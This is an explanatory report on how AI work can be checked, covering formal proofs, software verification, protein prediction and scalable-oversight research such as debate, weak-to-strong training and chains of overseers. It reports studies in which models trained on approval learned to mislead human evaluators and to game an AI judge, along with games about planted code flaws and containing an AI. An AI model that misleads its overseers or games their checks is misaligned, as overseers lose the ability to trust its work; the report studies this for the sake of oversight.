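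*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the formal statement well over a year before the proof appeared, so Alpöge and Claude could not have adjusted the statement to suit their argument.

Other statements are harder to read. The Xena post gives a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. The attempt is wrong because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries, depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the most exotic groups.

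The faulty version of Fermat's theorem would have caused little trouble, since it is false and nobody could have proved it. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous, because its proof will pass. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Among 290 theorems with code, Buzzard counted about 38 whose code did not state the paper's main result. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed could easily have assumed that it proved the main theorem.

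People can also disagree about which question a correct proof answers, and a proof checker cannot settle that disagreement. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. Lean had checked the proof, but mathematicians argued over whether it resolved the original prize question, according to Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*.

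### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Much of the first proof was unnecessary. Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that a team compressed it to about 76,000 lines within days. The new version appeared on 25 November, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed it too. It is more than 200 times shorter than the original and less than a sixth as long as the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, so specialists could conceivably read it all.

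The shorter proof may make the theorem easier to understand, but it did not make it more certain, since the long version was already correct. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who called the first version "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human yet understood it. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein had written a 265-page draft guide with the help of three AI systems. It reduced the argument to 13 statements in the language of classical number theory, but did not yet prove any of them outright.

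So people can be confident in a result without understanding its proof or trusting the system that found it. This directly contradicts the idea that people must verify a general system before they can rely on its work. However, the check covers only one theorem, so if Claude proposes another, someone has to run the checkers again.

### Software and its specifications

The same method works for programs. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes how cryptographic code already in production use was verified. One tool translates the code from Rust into Lean, purpose-written libraries specify exactly what it should compute, and AI systems write proofs that the translated code meets those specifications. Lean's kernel checks every proof, so an AI system's mistake could waste time but could not get faulty code approved. The user still has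 to trust that the translation matches the original code.

Until recently, the main obstacle to verifying software was writing the proofs. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, cites seL4, a verified operating system core whose 8,700 lines of C code needed about 165,000 lines of proof. When the team later added one feature, verifying the system again took about a person-year. De Moura told Superinteressante that proving software correct used to cost ten times as much as building it. Donaldson thinks language models could now make such projects routine because nobody has to trust the proofs they write.

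As proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is writing the specification. Suppose a company asks for a program that sorts a list of customers and specifies only that the output must be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and an AI system that has learned to do whatever passes the check may well find that program before one that sorts the list. To rule it out, the company also has to specify that the output must contain exactly the same customers as the input.

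For sorting, one more sentence fixes the problem. For larger programs, the specification can be almost as long as the program. By Donaldson's figures, CompCert, a verified compiler for the programming language C, has about 6,000 lines for the compiler and 4,000 defining the meaning of the languages it handles. Errors in those definitions could make the proof worthless in practice, and only people who know what C programs are supposed to do can find them. Cryptography is among the easier cases because its specifications are already mathematics, whereas a hospital's staff and patients may disagree about what its scheduling system should do.

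### Proteins and the laboratory

Researchers have no practical way to prove from first principles what shape a real protein will take, so they have to measure it. They may grow crystals of the protein and record how the crystals scatter X-rays, or freeze many copies of the protein and photograph them with an electron microscope. Either method can take months or years.

In 2012, Yudkowsky imagined an oracle that supplies the DNA for a cancer cure. Biologists then had no quick substitute for measuring the shape of a protein in the lab. Now a biologist can give the protein's sequence to AlphaFold, which had no part in designing it, and often see within minutes whether AlphaFold predicts the same shape as the oracle.

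AlphaFold gained that role because its predictions closely matched laboratory measurements. Since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested protein structure predictions blind. Its organisers find proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published, give the competing teams only the sequences, and compare the predictions with the measurements. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 scored a median of 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers consider about 90 comparable to a laboratory result. AlphaFold also gives a confidence score for each part of a structure, which researchers can check against measurements too.

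This evidence is statistical. No one has proved anything about AlphaFold's network comparable to the proofs for collision-avoidance networks. The contest shows how often AlphaFold is right about proteins like the ones tested, most of which came from living things. A sequence designed by another AI system might be quite different, and if that system had searched for sequences that AlphaFold predicted would fold into the desired shape, it might have found AlphaFold's mistakes, much as the adversary found KataGo's. Researchers therefore still need laboratory experiments to confirm the shape, and clinical trials, which take years more, to find out whether the protein cures cancer.

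AlphaFold's narrowness made this testing easier because one kind of measurement can check nearly all of its output. But the same measurement would test a structure predicted by a general model equally well.

### Advice without a cheap checker

For much of the work people most want to give a very capable system, neither a kernel nor a laboratory can check the result in time. Suppose a finance minister asks the system whether to raise a tax. The effects may take five years to appear, and by then a recession or a change of government will also have affected the economy. Nobody can run the same five years again without the tax. The minister's opponents may also disagree about whether the result was good, even if they accept the figures.

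An analyst can still check some parts of such advice by recalculating the sums, looking up the sources and running the forecasting model on earlier tax changes. These checks catch many errors, but they don't test the judgement that connects the evidence to the recommendation. The minister has no formal checker for that judgement and depends on people to assess it.

Long research projects raise the same difficulty, though less obviously. An AI agent might run hundreds of experiments over several months and report that one training method is safer than another. A reviewer can test the code, but checking whether the agent chose fair comparisons or left out unfavourable results may require repeating much of the project, which takes nearly as much work as the original research.

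The difference also affects which abilities improve fastest, because developers can train a system on millions of problems when a computer can score the answers. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's view that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at building AI. If he is right, systems may become far better at producing plans and designs before anyone has a better way to judge whether they are wise.

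### When checking becomes the bottleneck

Even where people know how to check the work, they may not have time. If AI speeds up one stage of research, such as proposing hypotheses or writing code, but testing goes no faster, unchecked work piles up.

Mathematics already has a backlog of unchecked work, even with the Lean kernel to check formal proofs. When Buzzard wrote his post in November, nobody had yet worked systematically through his four questions for many of the papers OpenAI had released the month before. Three papers without Lean code had already been retracted because of a sign error.

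AI companies face the problem in their own research. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic predicts that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of this work to overwhelm human reviewers long before any of it is too difficult for experts to understand. They found that the amount of code in leading open-source AI projects was growing while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line, and that code from automated accounts received the fewest comments per line. Comments are a rough measure of review, since a careful reviewer may find nothing to say.

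Their proposal, published in October 2026, is to test whether the people responsible for AI-written work understand it:

1. Independent auditors working inside the company choose a contribution, such as a finished experiment or a change to how a model is trained.
2. The people responsible explain it in a meeting that resembles the oral defence of a thesis, without help from AI. One person need not know everything, but somebody in the group has to understand each key aspect.
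3. The auditors grade the answers. They expect thorough knowledge of the design, what the code does and how the team did the work, and good familiarity with the findings. They don't expect anyone to explain the inner workings of the trained model beyond what the field as a whole understands.
4. If the group fails, it must stop developing that contribution, and the company must hold back any release that depends on it, until the group can show that it understands the work. The group can appeal.
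5. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release anything, and the company withdraws the affected releases.

Auditing a sample takes less work than auditing every contribution and can reveal a widespread problem. If people did not understand a fifth of their contributions, ten random audits would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of finding at least one of these. If they did not understand one in a thousand, the chance would be only about 1%. Auditors can improve on this by choosing the most important contributions, but a small change can also do serious damage.

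The audits check people's understanding rather than the work itself, and a team can understand an experiment thoroughly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Bodkin and colleagues argue that understanding makes mistakes and sabotage easier to notice, and they cite evidence that people verify more carefully when they expect to answer for a decision. They have not yet shown that the audits would catch faults that ordinary review misses.

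### The task matters more than the system

How easily AI work can be checked depends on the task, as the Riemann proof shows on a small scale. Besides the Lean code, Alpöge published a short note in ordinary language about how the argument works. He warned in a footnote that his account of Claude's parts relied on a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense". Although AI produced both the proof and the summary, and both concerned the same mathematics, the kernel could check only the proof. Checking the summary required a mathematician who understood it.

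Narrow systems also vary in how easily their work can be checked. A scheduling program's timetable is easy to check, but KataGo, which only plays Go, may choose a move in a difficult position that is too hard for any human expert to check. Restricting a system to one task therefore makes its work easier to check only if that task has a good checker, and the same checker can be used when a general system does that task.

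## Do guarantees of quality and honesty weaken as AI passes human level?

For a proof or a protein structure, people can rely on an independent check. For tax policy or a long research project, they mostly rely on somebody's opinion of the result, and that opinion is worth less when the system is better at the task than the person judging it. The argument that guarantees weaken as AI passes human level builds on this in four steps:

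1. A guarantee needs a number, and for most work the number comes from counting a system's mistakes.
2. Somebody has to recognise a mistake before anyone can count it.
3. A judge who is better at the task than the system notices most of its mistakes. Once the system is better than the judge, more of the remaining mistakes are ones that the judge cannot see.
4. Developers who train a system on the judge's approval reward whatever wins approval. If the judge cannot tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, they reward being convincing.

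A system that surpasses its human judges may still make fewer mistakes every year, even as people lose their basis for estimating how many it makes.

Researchers call the search for a remedy scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The survey *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that researchers have to compare an oversight method's verdicts with the right answers to show that it works, but people need the method precisely where they struggle to find those answers. Experiments therefore use questions whose answers the researchers already know, and give the judge less time, information or ability than the system has.

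### How objections lose their value

Suppose a judge answers yes/no questions correctly 90% of the time, and an AI system answers the same questions. Their errors are independent, so the AI being wrong about a question tells nobody whether the judge is wrong too. If the judge is right with probability *j* and the AI with probability *a*, the judge is right in this share of their disagreements:

*j*(1 − *a*) / [*j*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *j*)]

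With *j* = 0.9 and *a* = 0.8, this is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 69%. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 questions as the AI improves.

| AI's accuracy | AI's mistakes | Mistakes the judge disputes | Correct answers the judge disputes | Judge right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 99% | 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 0.9 | 99.9 | 0.9% |

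The judge disputes nine-tenths of the AI's mistakes in every row, but the objections lose their value as the AI's mistakes become rare and the judge's do not. When the AI is right 99% of the time, siding with the judge in every dispute would lower accuracy to 90%, even though the AI has not tried to mislead anybody.

The judge's objections can still show people which answers to recheck. In the 99% row, an answer the judge disputes has about an 8% chance of being wrong, compared with about 0.1% for an answer the judge accepts. A second check of the 108 disputed answers could find nine of the ten mistakes. But the second check has to be better than the judge, and for some tasks nobody has such a check.

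The judge's marks also become a poor measure of the AI. A judge who is right 90% of the time agrees with the AI that is right 99% of the time on 89.2% of questions, but a judge who is right 89.2% of the time would agree just as often with an AI that never made a mistake. To tell these cases apart, a developer has to know the judge's accuracy to within less than a percentage point, which requires a large set of questions that somebody else can answer with confidence.

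In practice, a model's errors are seldom independent of its judge's. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they pick up some of the same misconceptions, and a judge who shares a misconception will not object to it. Training on the judge's verdicts makes this worse, because it removes the mistakes the judge notices and leaves the others. In the extreme case, the judge disputes none of the remaining mistakes.

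### Truthfulness and honesty come apart

Everything so far concerns quality, meaning whether the answers are right. Honesty depends on what the system believes, so it needs a different kind of evidence. In addition to truthfulness and honesty, *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines a third property, calling a system undeluded if its beliefs are true. A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, but a system with only one of these properties may state falsehoods.

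Suppose a system tells an engineer that a bridge can carry a 40-tonne lorry.

| | The bridge can carry it | The bridge cannot carry it |
|---|---|---|
| The system believes it can | Honest and truthful | Honest but wrong |
| The system believes it cannot | Dishonest, though the statement is true | Dishonest and wrong |

The engineer can find out which column applies by running a load test. Neither the test nor the system's sentence shows which row applies, because the system produces the same sentence in all four cases.

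Guarantees of honesty were already weak when AI systems were much less capable than people. With a less capable system, however, people often have indirect evidence of dishonesty. For example, they may know that a statement is false and that the system gave someone else the correct answer an hour earlier, which suggests that it "knew" better. People lose this kind of evidence when they can no longer judge whether the statement is true.

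Evans and colleagues doubt that a rule requiring honesty would be enough, even with good tools for reading a system's beliefs. Nobody has settled what counts as a belief in such a system, and a developer who wanted to avoid the rule could build a system that is especially hard to interpret. A large service may also combine many AI components and could mislead users through one that believes what it says, much as a company can mislead customers through a spokesperson who sincerely believes what colleagues have told her.

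They also describe a problem they call strategic delusion. If training rewards a false statement and penalises the system for saying things it believes are false, the system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the statement. It would then pass a perfect lie detector and still mislead people.

They therefore propose a standard of truthfulness that requires AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI system of the time could feasibly have recognised as too likely to be false. An adjudicator can apply this standard without looking inside the system, but has to find out what is true. Evans and colleagues accept that this becomes harder as AI improves, and compare the extreme case to a hunter-gatherer assessing the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs.

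A true statement can also mislead, as when an adviser mentions only a fund's three best years. Evans and colleagues suggest asking the system a follow-up question, such as whether a trusted third party would consider its earlier statement misleading. This method, which they call truthfulness amplification, extends the standard of truthfulness from single sentences to the impression they leave, provided that the user thinks to ask and the system answers truthfully.

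### What training on approval rewards

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested the fourth step of the argument. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the common method of training a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The researchers trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write short programs. They used rewards that imitated human ratings and did not ask either model to mislead anyone. They then paid people to judge answers from before and after the training, allowing three minutes for a question and ten for a program.

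The training made people more likely to approve the answers but barely made the answers more accurate. Approval rose by 14.3 percentage points for programs and, depending on the reward, by 6.0 or 9.4 points for questions. People also became worse at spotting errors. In one version of the question task, they accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before the training and 65.1% afterwards. Their overall error rate in that version rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

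These models were not superhuman. Readers without a time limit had established the correct answers, and the evaluators could probably have found many of them in an hour. The experiment shows that a system can exceed its judge's ability to check its answers simply because the judge has too little time, and that this can happen well below the human level if training encourages it.

People might learn from experience which systems to trust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong et al., 2026) tested this with questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts that people typically got wrong about half the time. Each participant discussed five questions with an AI adviser. On the first four, the adviser always argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others. The researchers then measured how often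 the adviser persuaded people on the fifth question.

When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they calibrated their trust well. The reliable adviser persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues found that a good record gave an adviser no advantage. The researchers also found little sign that arguing for the truth is easier. True claims were more persuasive only when participants had been confident in their original answer.

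To learn how far to trust an adviser, people in this experiment needed to find out whether it had been right, but they did not need to understand its reasoning. Someone using a superhuman system gets that feedback the next day on a weather forecast, but may never get it on advice about constitutional reform. A good record on questions that people can check is some evidence about the system's answers to other questions only if it behaves the same way on both.

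### Two advocates instead of one

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. The hope is that exposing a false claim is easier than defending one. If so, telling the truth is the best way to win, and the judge only has to follow the exchange, not find the answer alone.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate with questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. They compared it with a single adviser who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

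| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% correct | 54% correct | 76% correct |
| People | 60% correct | 78% correct | 88% correct |

The researchers also made the speakers more persuasive by generating several arguments each time and keeping the one a model rated most convincing. This made the AI judges less accurate when they heard a single adviser, as we would expect if guarantees weaken as AI becomes more capable. When the judges heard two debaters, their accuracy rose, because the extra persuasiveness helped the debater with the correct answer more.

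However, the judges in that experiment lacked information, not ability. The debaters could quote the story, and a program verified each quotation, so the judges had a small but reliable output checker. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested AI judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic tasks in which the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate still beat a single adviser on every task. But when nothing was hidden, a weak judge that read a debate did only slightly better or no better than one that answered alone.

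In another version of the 2024 experiments, the single adviser chose which answer to defend. Judges found it equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong. Kenton and colleagues conclude that training a system on such verdicts could reinforce its existing mistakes. With an opponent present, judges were much better at noticing a wrong choice, though slightly worse at accepting a right one.

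*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results. In its tests, one model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic clearly helped in three of five pairings of strong and weak models and made no measurable difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge summarised the critic's objections instead of checking them. This pattern is plausible, but five pairings are too few to establish it as a general rule.

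The critic helped mainly by reducing the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted, which fell by 7 to 10 percentage points in the three successful pairings. Almost all of this reduction came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. A wider capability gap need not weaken the critic, because the critic can be the same model as the system it criticises. But the judge must still be able to check what the critic points out, and that may become harder as the gap grows.

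### Debates before human judges

Most of these tests used AI judges, which are cheaper than people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as whether supersonic airliners ever had an established market. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic.

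Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser barely changed it. Each question had two possible answers, so 57.6% is only 7.6 points better than random guessing. A developer could use such verdicts as a weak training signal over many questions, but could not treat any single verdict as a guarantee.

AI judges did not benefit as consistently. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although a drop of that size could be due to chance. Larger panels of AI judges did not help significantly. If seven judges are each right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 71% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 60% of the time when they all make the same errors. Carro and colleagues found that in panels of copies of the same model, the only judge with the right answer gave it up more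 often than the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it. More varied panels showed the opposite pattern.

Human judges also respond to style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, generated debates about detective stories with known culprits. They then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a common bias, for example by adding jargon or length, without changing the story's facts. Among 369 people, the rewriting shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect.

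Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so an arbitrary change of style would probably have less effect. But training that rewards winning also selects speeches that persuade the judge. Only one side had the advantage in each debate, so the experiment did not test whether the effects would partly cancel out if both debaters learned the same tricks.

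*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) examines a model over the course of training with RLAIF, which is like RLHF except that an AI judge supplies the ratings. The researchers trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself, and the model in training soon did better. The researchers knew the correct answers but did not use them in the ratings.

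When the model only had to convince the judge, its ratings kept rising while its answers became less accurate. This is the fourth step of the argument, in a setting where researchers could measure it. When the same model also played a critic who attacked each solution, the judge remained about as good at telling right from wrong for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% for training on the correct answers. The stability matters more than the higher peak, because a developer who does not know the correct answers cannot see when accuracy starts to fall, and so does not know when to stop training.

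The result depended on limiting the length of the critic's objections. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, even against correct solutions. Limits of up to 150 words solved this, but they may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that unless developers restrict the debaters, debate training will probably lead them to exploit the judge.

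Developers may not yet be using any of these methods outside research. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues knew of no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

A weak judge's verdicts may be good enough to train a stronger system even if they are often wrong. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) tested this by training stronger models on labels from weaker ones. The stronger models outperformed the weaker ones, which suggests that a strong model already has abilities that weak supervision can bring out.

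The student's accuracy depends on what kind of mistakes the teacher makes. If a teacher mislabels a random tenth of its examples, the student cannot predict which ones, and the simplest rule that fits the data is usually the correct one. If the teacher mislabels every answer that contradicts a popular belief, the student can learn that pattern as easily as any other. Continued training then makes the student more like the teacher and less accurate.

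*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) supports this picture with theorems and small experiments. The teacher's quality and the training objective are the main limits on the student, and training for too long makes the student fit the teacher's errors. The paper also shows that when the task is to predict a quantity, the student beats the teacher by at least as much as the two disagree, under certain assumptions. Disagreement can therefore be a sign of progress, as in the 99% row of the table above. The theorem explains how quality can keep rising, but it does not supply the number that a guarantee needs, because an overseer cannot tell from it whether its assumptions hold for a particular system.

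### Chains of overseers

People might also supervise a very capable system through intermediaries. They would first check a slightly stronger system, then use it to check a stronger one, and so on. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how well this would work. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent, and measured skill with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If the overseer has a rating of *G* in the game and the opponent has a rating of *H*, the overseer wins with probability

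*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

Equal ratings give 50%. An overseer who is 400 points behind wins one game in 11.

The researchers also took a general rating for each model from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots and choose the better one. They assumed that skill at any particular game depends on general ability in three phases. Below some level, a model cannot play sensibly at all, so small improvements make no difference. Above that level, its rating in the game rises linearly with its general ability. Eventually the model plays as well as anyone can, and further ability adds nothing. For example, two perfect tic-tac-toe players always draw, however intelligent they are.

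If this model is right, a growing capability gap does not always weaken oversight. In a game where extra capability soon stops helping, a modestly capable overseer can compete with any opponent. Otherwise, the outcome depends on how quickly each side's performance improves with capability. In the researchers' debate game, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters did not. In a game about finding a flaw that another model had deliberately planted in a program, greater capability helped the opponent more than the overseer.

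A simple case shows how chaining works. Suppose the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, but the two have the same rating in the game. Each extra point of general ability adds one point to the game rating for either role. The overseer succeeds 50% of the time if it checks the final system directly.

An intermediary added halfway up the scale would be 200 points weaker as an opponent than the final system, so the first overseer would beat it 76% of the time. Once people trusted the intermediary, it would become an overseer 200 points stronger than the first, and it would also succeed against the final system 76% of the time. Both checks have to succeed, so the overall chance of success is 0.76 × 0.76, or 58%.

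| Number of checks | Overseer's advantage in each | Chance that each succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 points | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 267 points | 82% | 56% |
| 10 | 360 points | 89% | 31% |

More checks make each one easier but create more chances to fail, so two checks work best in this example. The example also favors the overseer, because it assumes a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability. If the game favored neither side, a single check would succeed 9% of the time and two checks only 6%, so adding an intermediary would reduce the chance of success.

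Engels and colleagues applied this calculation to four games, using the best number of checks for each. For a gap of 400 points, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a party game about finding a hidden enemy), 10.0% in the game about planted flaws, and 9.4% in a simulated attempt to contain an AI system. The debate figure is barely above the 50% that a judge would get by picking a side at random. The rates fell further as the gap grew.

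These figures are not reliable forecasts, because the models were playing assigned roles in games much simpler than real supervision. The researchers measured single contests and calculated the chains from them, assuming that the straight-line trends continue and that each check succeeds or fails independently. The checks might not be independent if an early overseer approved a flawed intermediary, because the flaw might affect every later check.

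Still, the calculation illustrates how demanding a guarantee is. If people had to repeat an oversight procedure for each new system and it succeeded 99% of the time, the chance of no failures would drop below half after 69 rounds.

### Splitting the work into smaller checks

A judge who cannot assess a whole answer may still be able to assess its parts. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when this gives a guarantee. The judge repeatedly picks a small check, asks the system for the details and carries it out. The judge rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it only after enough have passed. If each check has a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the system answers, the judge can limit the chance of accepting one, no matter how much more capable the system is.

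Suppose a system claims that a table of numbers *C* is the product of two others, *A* and *B*, each with 100 rows and 100 columns. Computing the product in the usual way takes a million multiplications. The judge can instead check the claim with at most 30,000, by choosing a random list *r* of 100 zeros and ones and comparing *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. If *C* is wrong anywhere, the two results differ at least half the time, as long as the system could not predict *r*. After five such comparisons, each with a new *r*, the chance of accepting a wrong product is at most 1 in 32.

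Random checks work well here because a single wrong number affects half of all possible comparisons. Many mistakes are easier to miss. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference schedule with a list of requirements that the organiser can each check quickly. If a schedule breaks one of 20 requirements, a random check finds the problem one time in 20. The organiser would need 59 random checks to bring the chance of missing it below 5%, so it would be quicker to check all 20 requirements.

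People also make mistakes when checking. If the organiser carries out each check correctly 98% of the time, a correct claim is guaranteed only about a 90% chance of passing five checks, and about a 30% chance of passing 59. With more checks, the organiser is therefore less likely to accept a false claim but more likely to reject a true one. When the researchers tested a version of their procedure with AI models in both roles, answers that the checking model accepted without changes were more accurate for some pairs of models but not for others. They have not yet measured how reliably people carry out such checks.

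Zhang and colleagues describe earlier experiments, from 2020, in which each human judge saw one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but they often disagreed about single steps, and combining their verdicts gave unreliable results. An argument can also fail as a whole even if every step looks reasonable, for instance because it leaves out an important alternative.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) takes a different approach to formal guarantees for agents that carry out a series of actions. It uses conformal methods, which typically set a threshold for caution from earlier cases with known outcomes, so that the error rate stays below a chosen limit if new cases resemble the old ones. The overseer does not have to win an argument with the agent, but methods of this kind still depend on somebody being able to tell good outcomes from bad ones.

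### Consistency, time and tools

A judge who cannot tell whether an answer is true may still notice that two answers contradict each other. For example, if a system gives a 70% chance that a law will pass and, when somebody rephrases the question, a 50% chance that it will fail, even a judge who knows nothing about politics can see that at least one figure is wrong.

For yes/no questions, consistency checks can give a minimum error rate. Suppose a tester asks each question in two equivalent ways and gets contradictory answers to 6% of the questions. Exactly one answer in each contradictory pair is wrong, so at least 3% of all the answers are wrong. A guarantee needs a maximum error rate, which these checks can't give because a system that gives the same wrong answer every time passes them. They can therefore show that a system is unreliable but not that it is reliable, and training a system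 to pass them might only make its errors more uniform.

Judges might also do better with more time, internet access or help from an AI model. In an encouraging early experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could chat with an unreliable language model answered difficult questions better than either they or the model did alone.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed that data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people did worse when they talked to the model for more than one turn. The improvement may have come simply from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model. This works as long as people know things the model does not, so it should help less as models learn more.

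They then ran two studies in which participants knew that GPT-4 was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". In the first, some participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. This improved their accuracy when the model was wrong, but not overall. In the second, all participants could research the model's answers online, and some also had its guidance on how to research them. After the research, participants were more confident in the model's answers, even when those were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute such results to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for existing beliefs.

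Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments and found that combining people with AI usually beat either alone when the people were better at the task, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This matches the disagreement example, in which a person who overrules a better system mostly introduces errors.

More time and tools help most when they lead to a fact that settles the question. With another hour, for example, the evaluators in Wen et al.'s experiment could have read the whole passage.

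### There is no single human level

AI systems pass human level at different times on different tasks, although the argument is framed as if this happened once. Elasky and colleagues observe that AI models already rival the best people in areas where a program can check the answers, such as mathematics and competitive programming, but lag in areas such as creative writing and the design of experiments. This gap exists partly because automatic checks make training easier. AI has therefore tended to pass people first on tasks where guarantees of quality depend least on human judges.

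What counts as human level also depends on who is judging. A system surpasses a patient with no medical training long before it surpasses a specialist, so the patient cannot rely on spotting its mistakes even if doctors still can. Most participants in the debate experiments were in the patient's position.

Whether somebody can score a system's work matters more here than whether the system is narrow. KataGo is far better at Go than any person, yet anyone can count its wins and losses. It also makes no statements about the world, so honesty is hardly an issue. A narrow system that assessed the artistic merit of poems would have no such score, so its developers would have to rely on judges from the start.

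Guarantees of quality and honesty are more likely to weaken for general systems, because these systems take on both tasks whose answers can be checked and tasks whose answers can't, and they can argue for their answers. Suppose a hospital uses one model to read scans and to advise patients on whether to have surgery. The hospital can use biopsies to measure how often the readings are wrong, even if the model reads scans better than every radiologist on staff. It has no similar test for the advice, and it can't infer from the model's record on scans how often the advice is wrong.

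## How reliable and honest do today's general systems prove in tests?

Researchers can use tasks with known answers to test whether general systems become less accurate or less honest as they grow more capable. In tests published in late 2026, the strongest models mostly did better than weaker ones. But models may behave differently on tasks other than the ones the testers chose.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

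*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 general models on 544 questions that most people can answer. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Others test simple arithmetic, everyday physics or the ability to follow an instruction exactly. The models answered each question in a single reply, without tools.

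The questions form 136 families, each with four closely related versions. The researchers asked each question repeatedly and scored the models on both single answers and whole families.

| What the model has to do | Result for the five best models |
|---|---|
| Answer correctly on one try | 96–98% |
| Succeed at least once in a family | 100% |
| Succeed consistently across repeated tries and related versions | 80.5–92.4%, average 85.8% |

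Even these models therefore made at least one mistake in about one family in seven. Weaker models were much less consistent, and one succeeded consistently in only 18.6% of families. At least on easy questions, the more accurate models were also more consistent.

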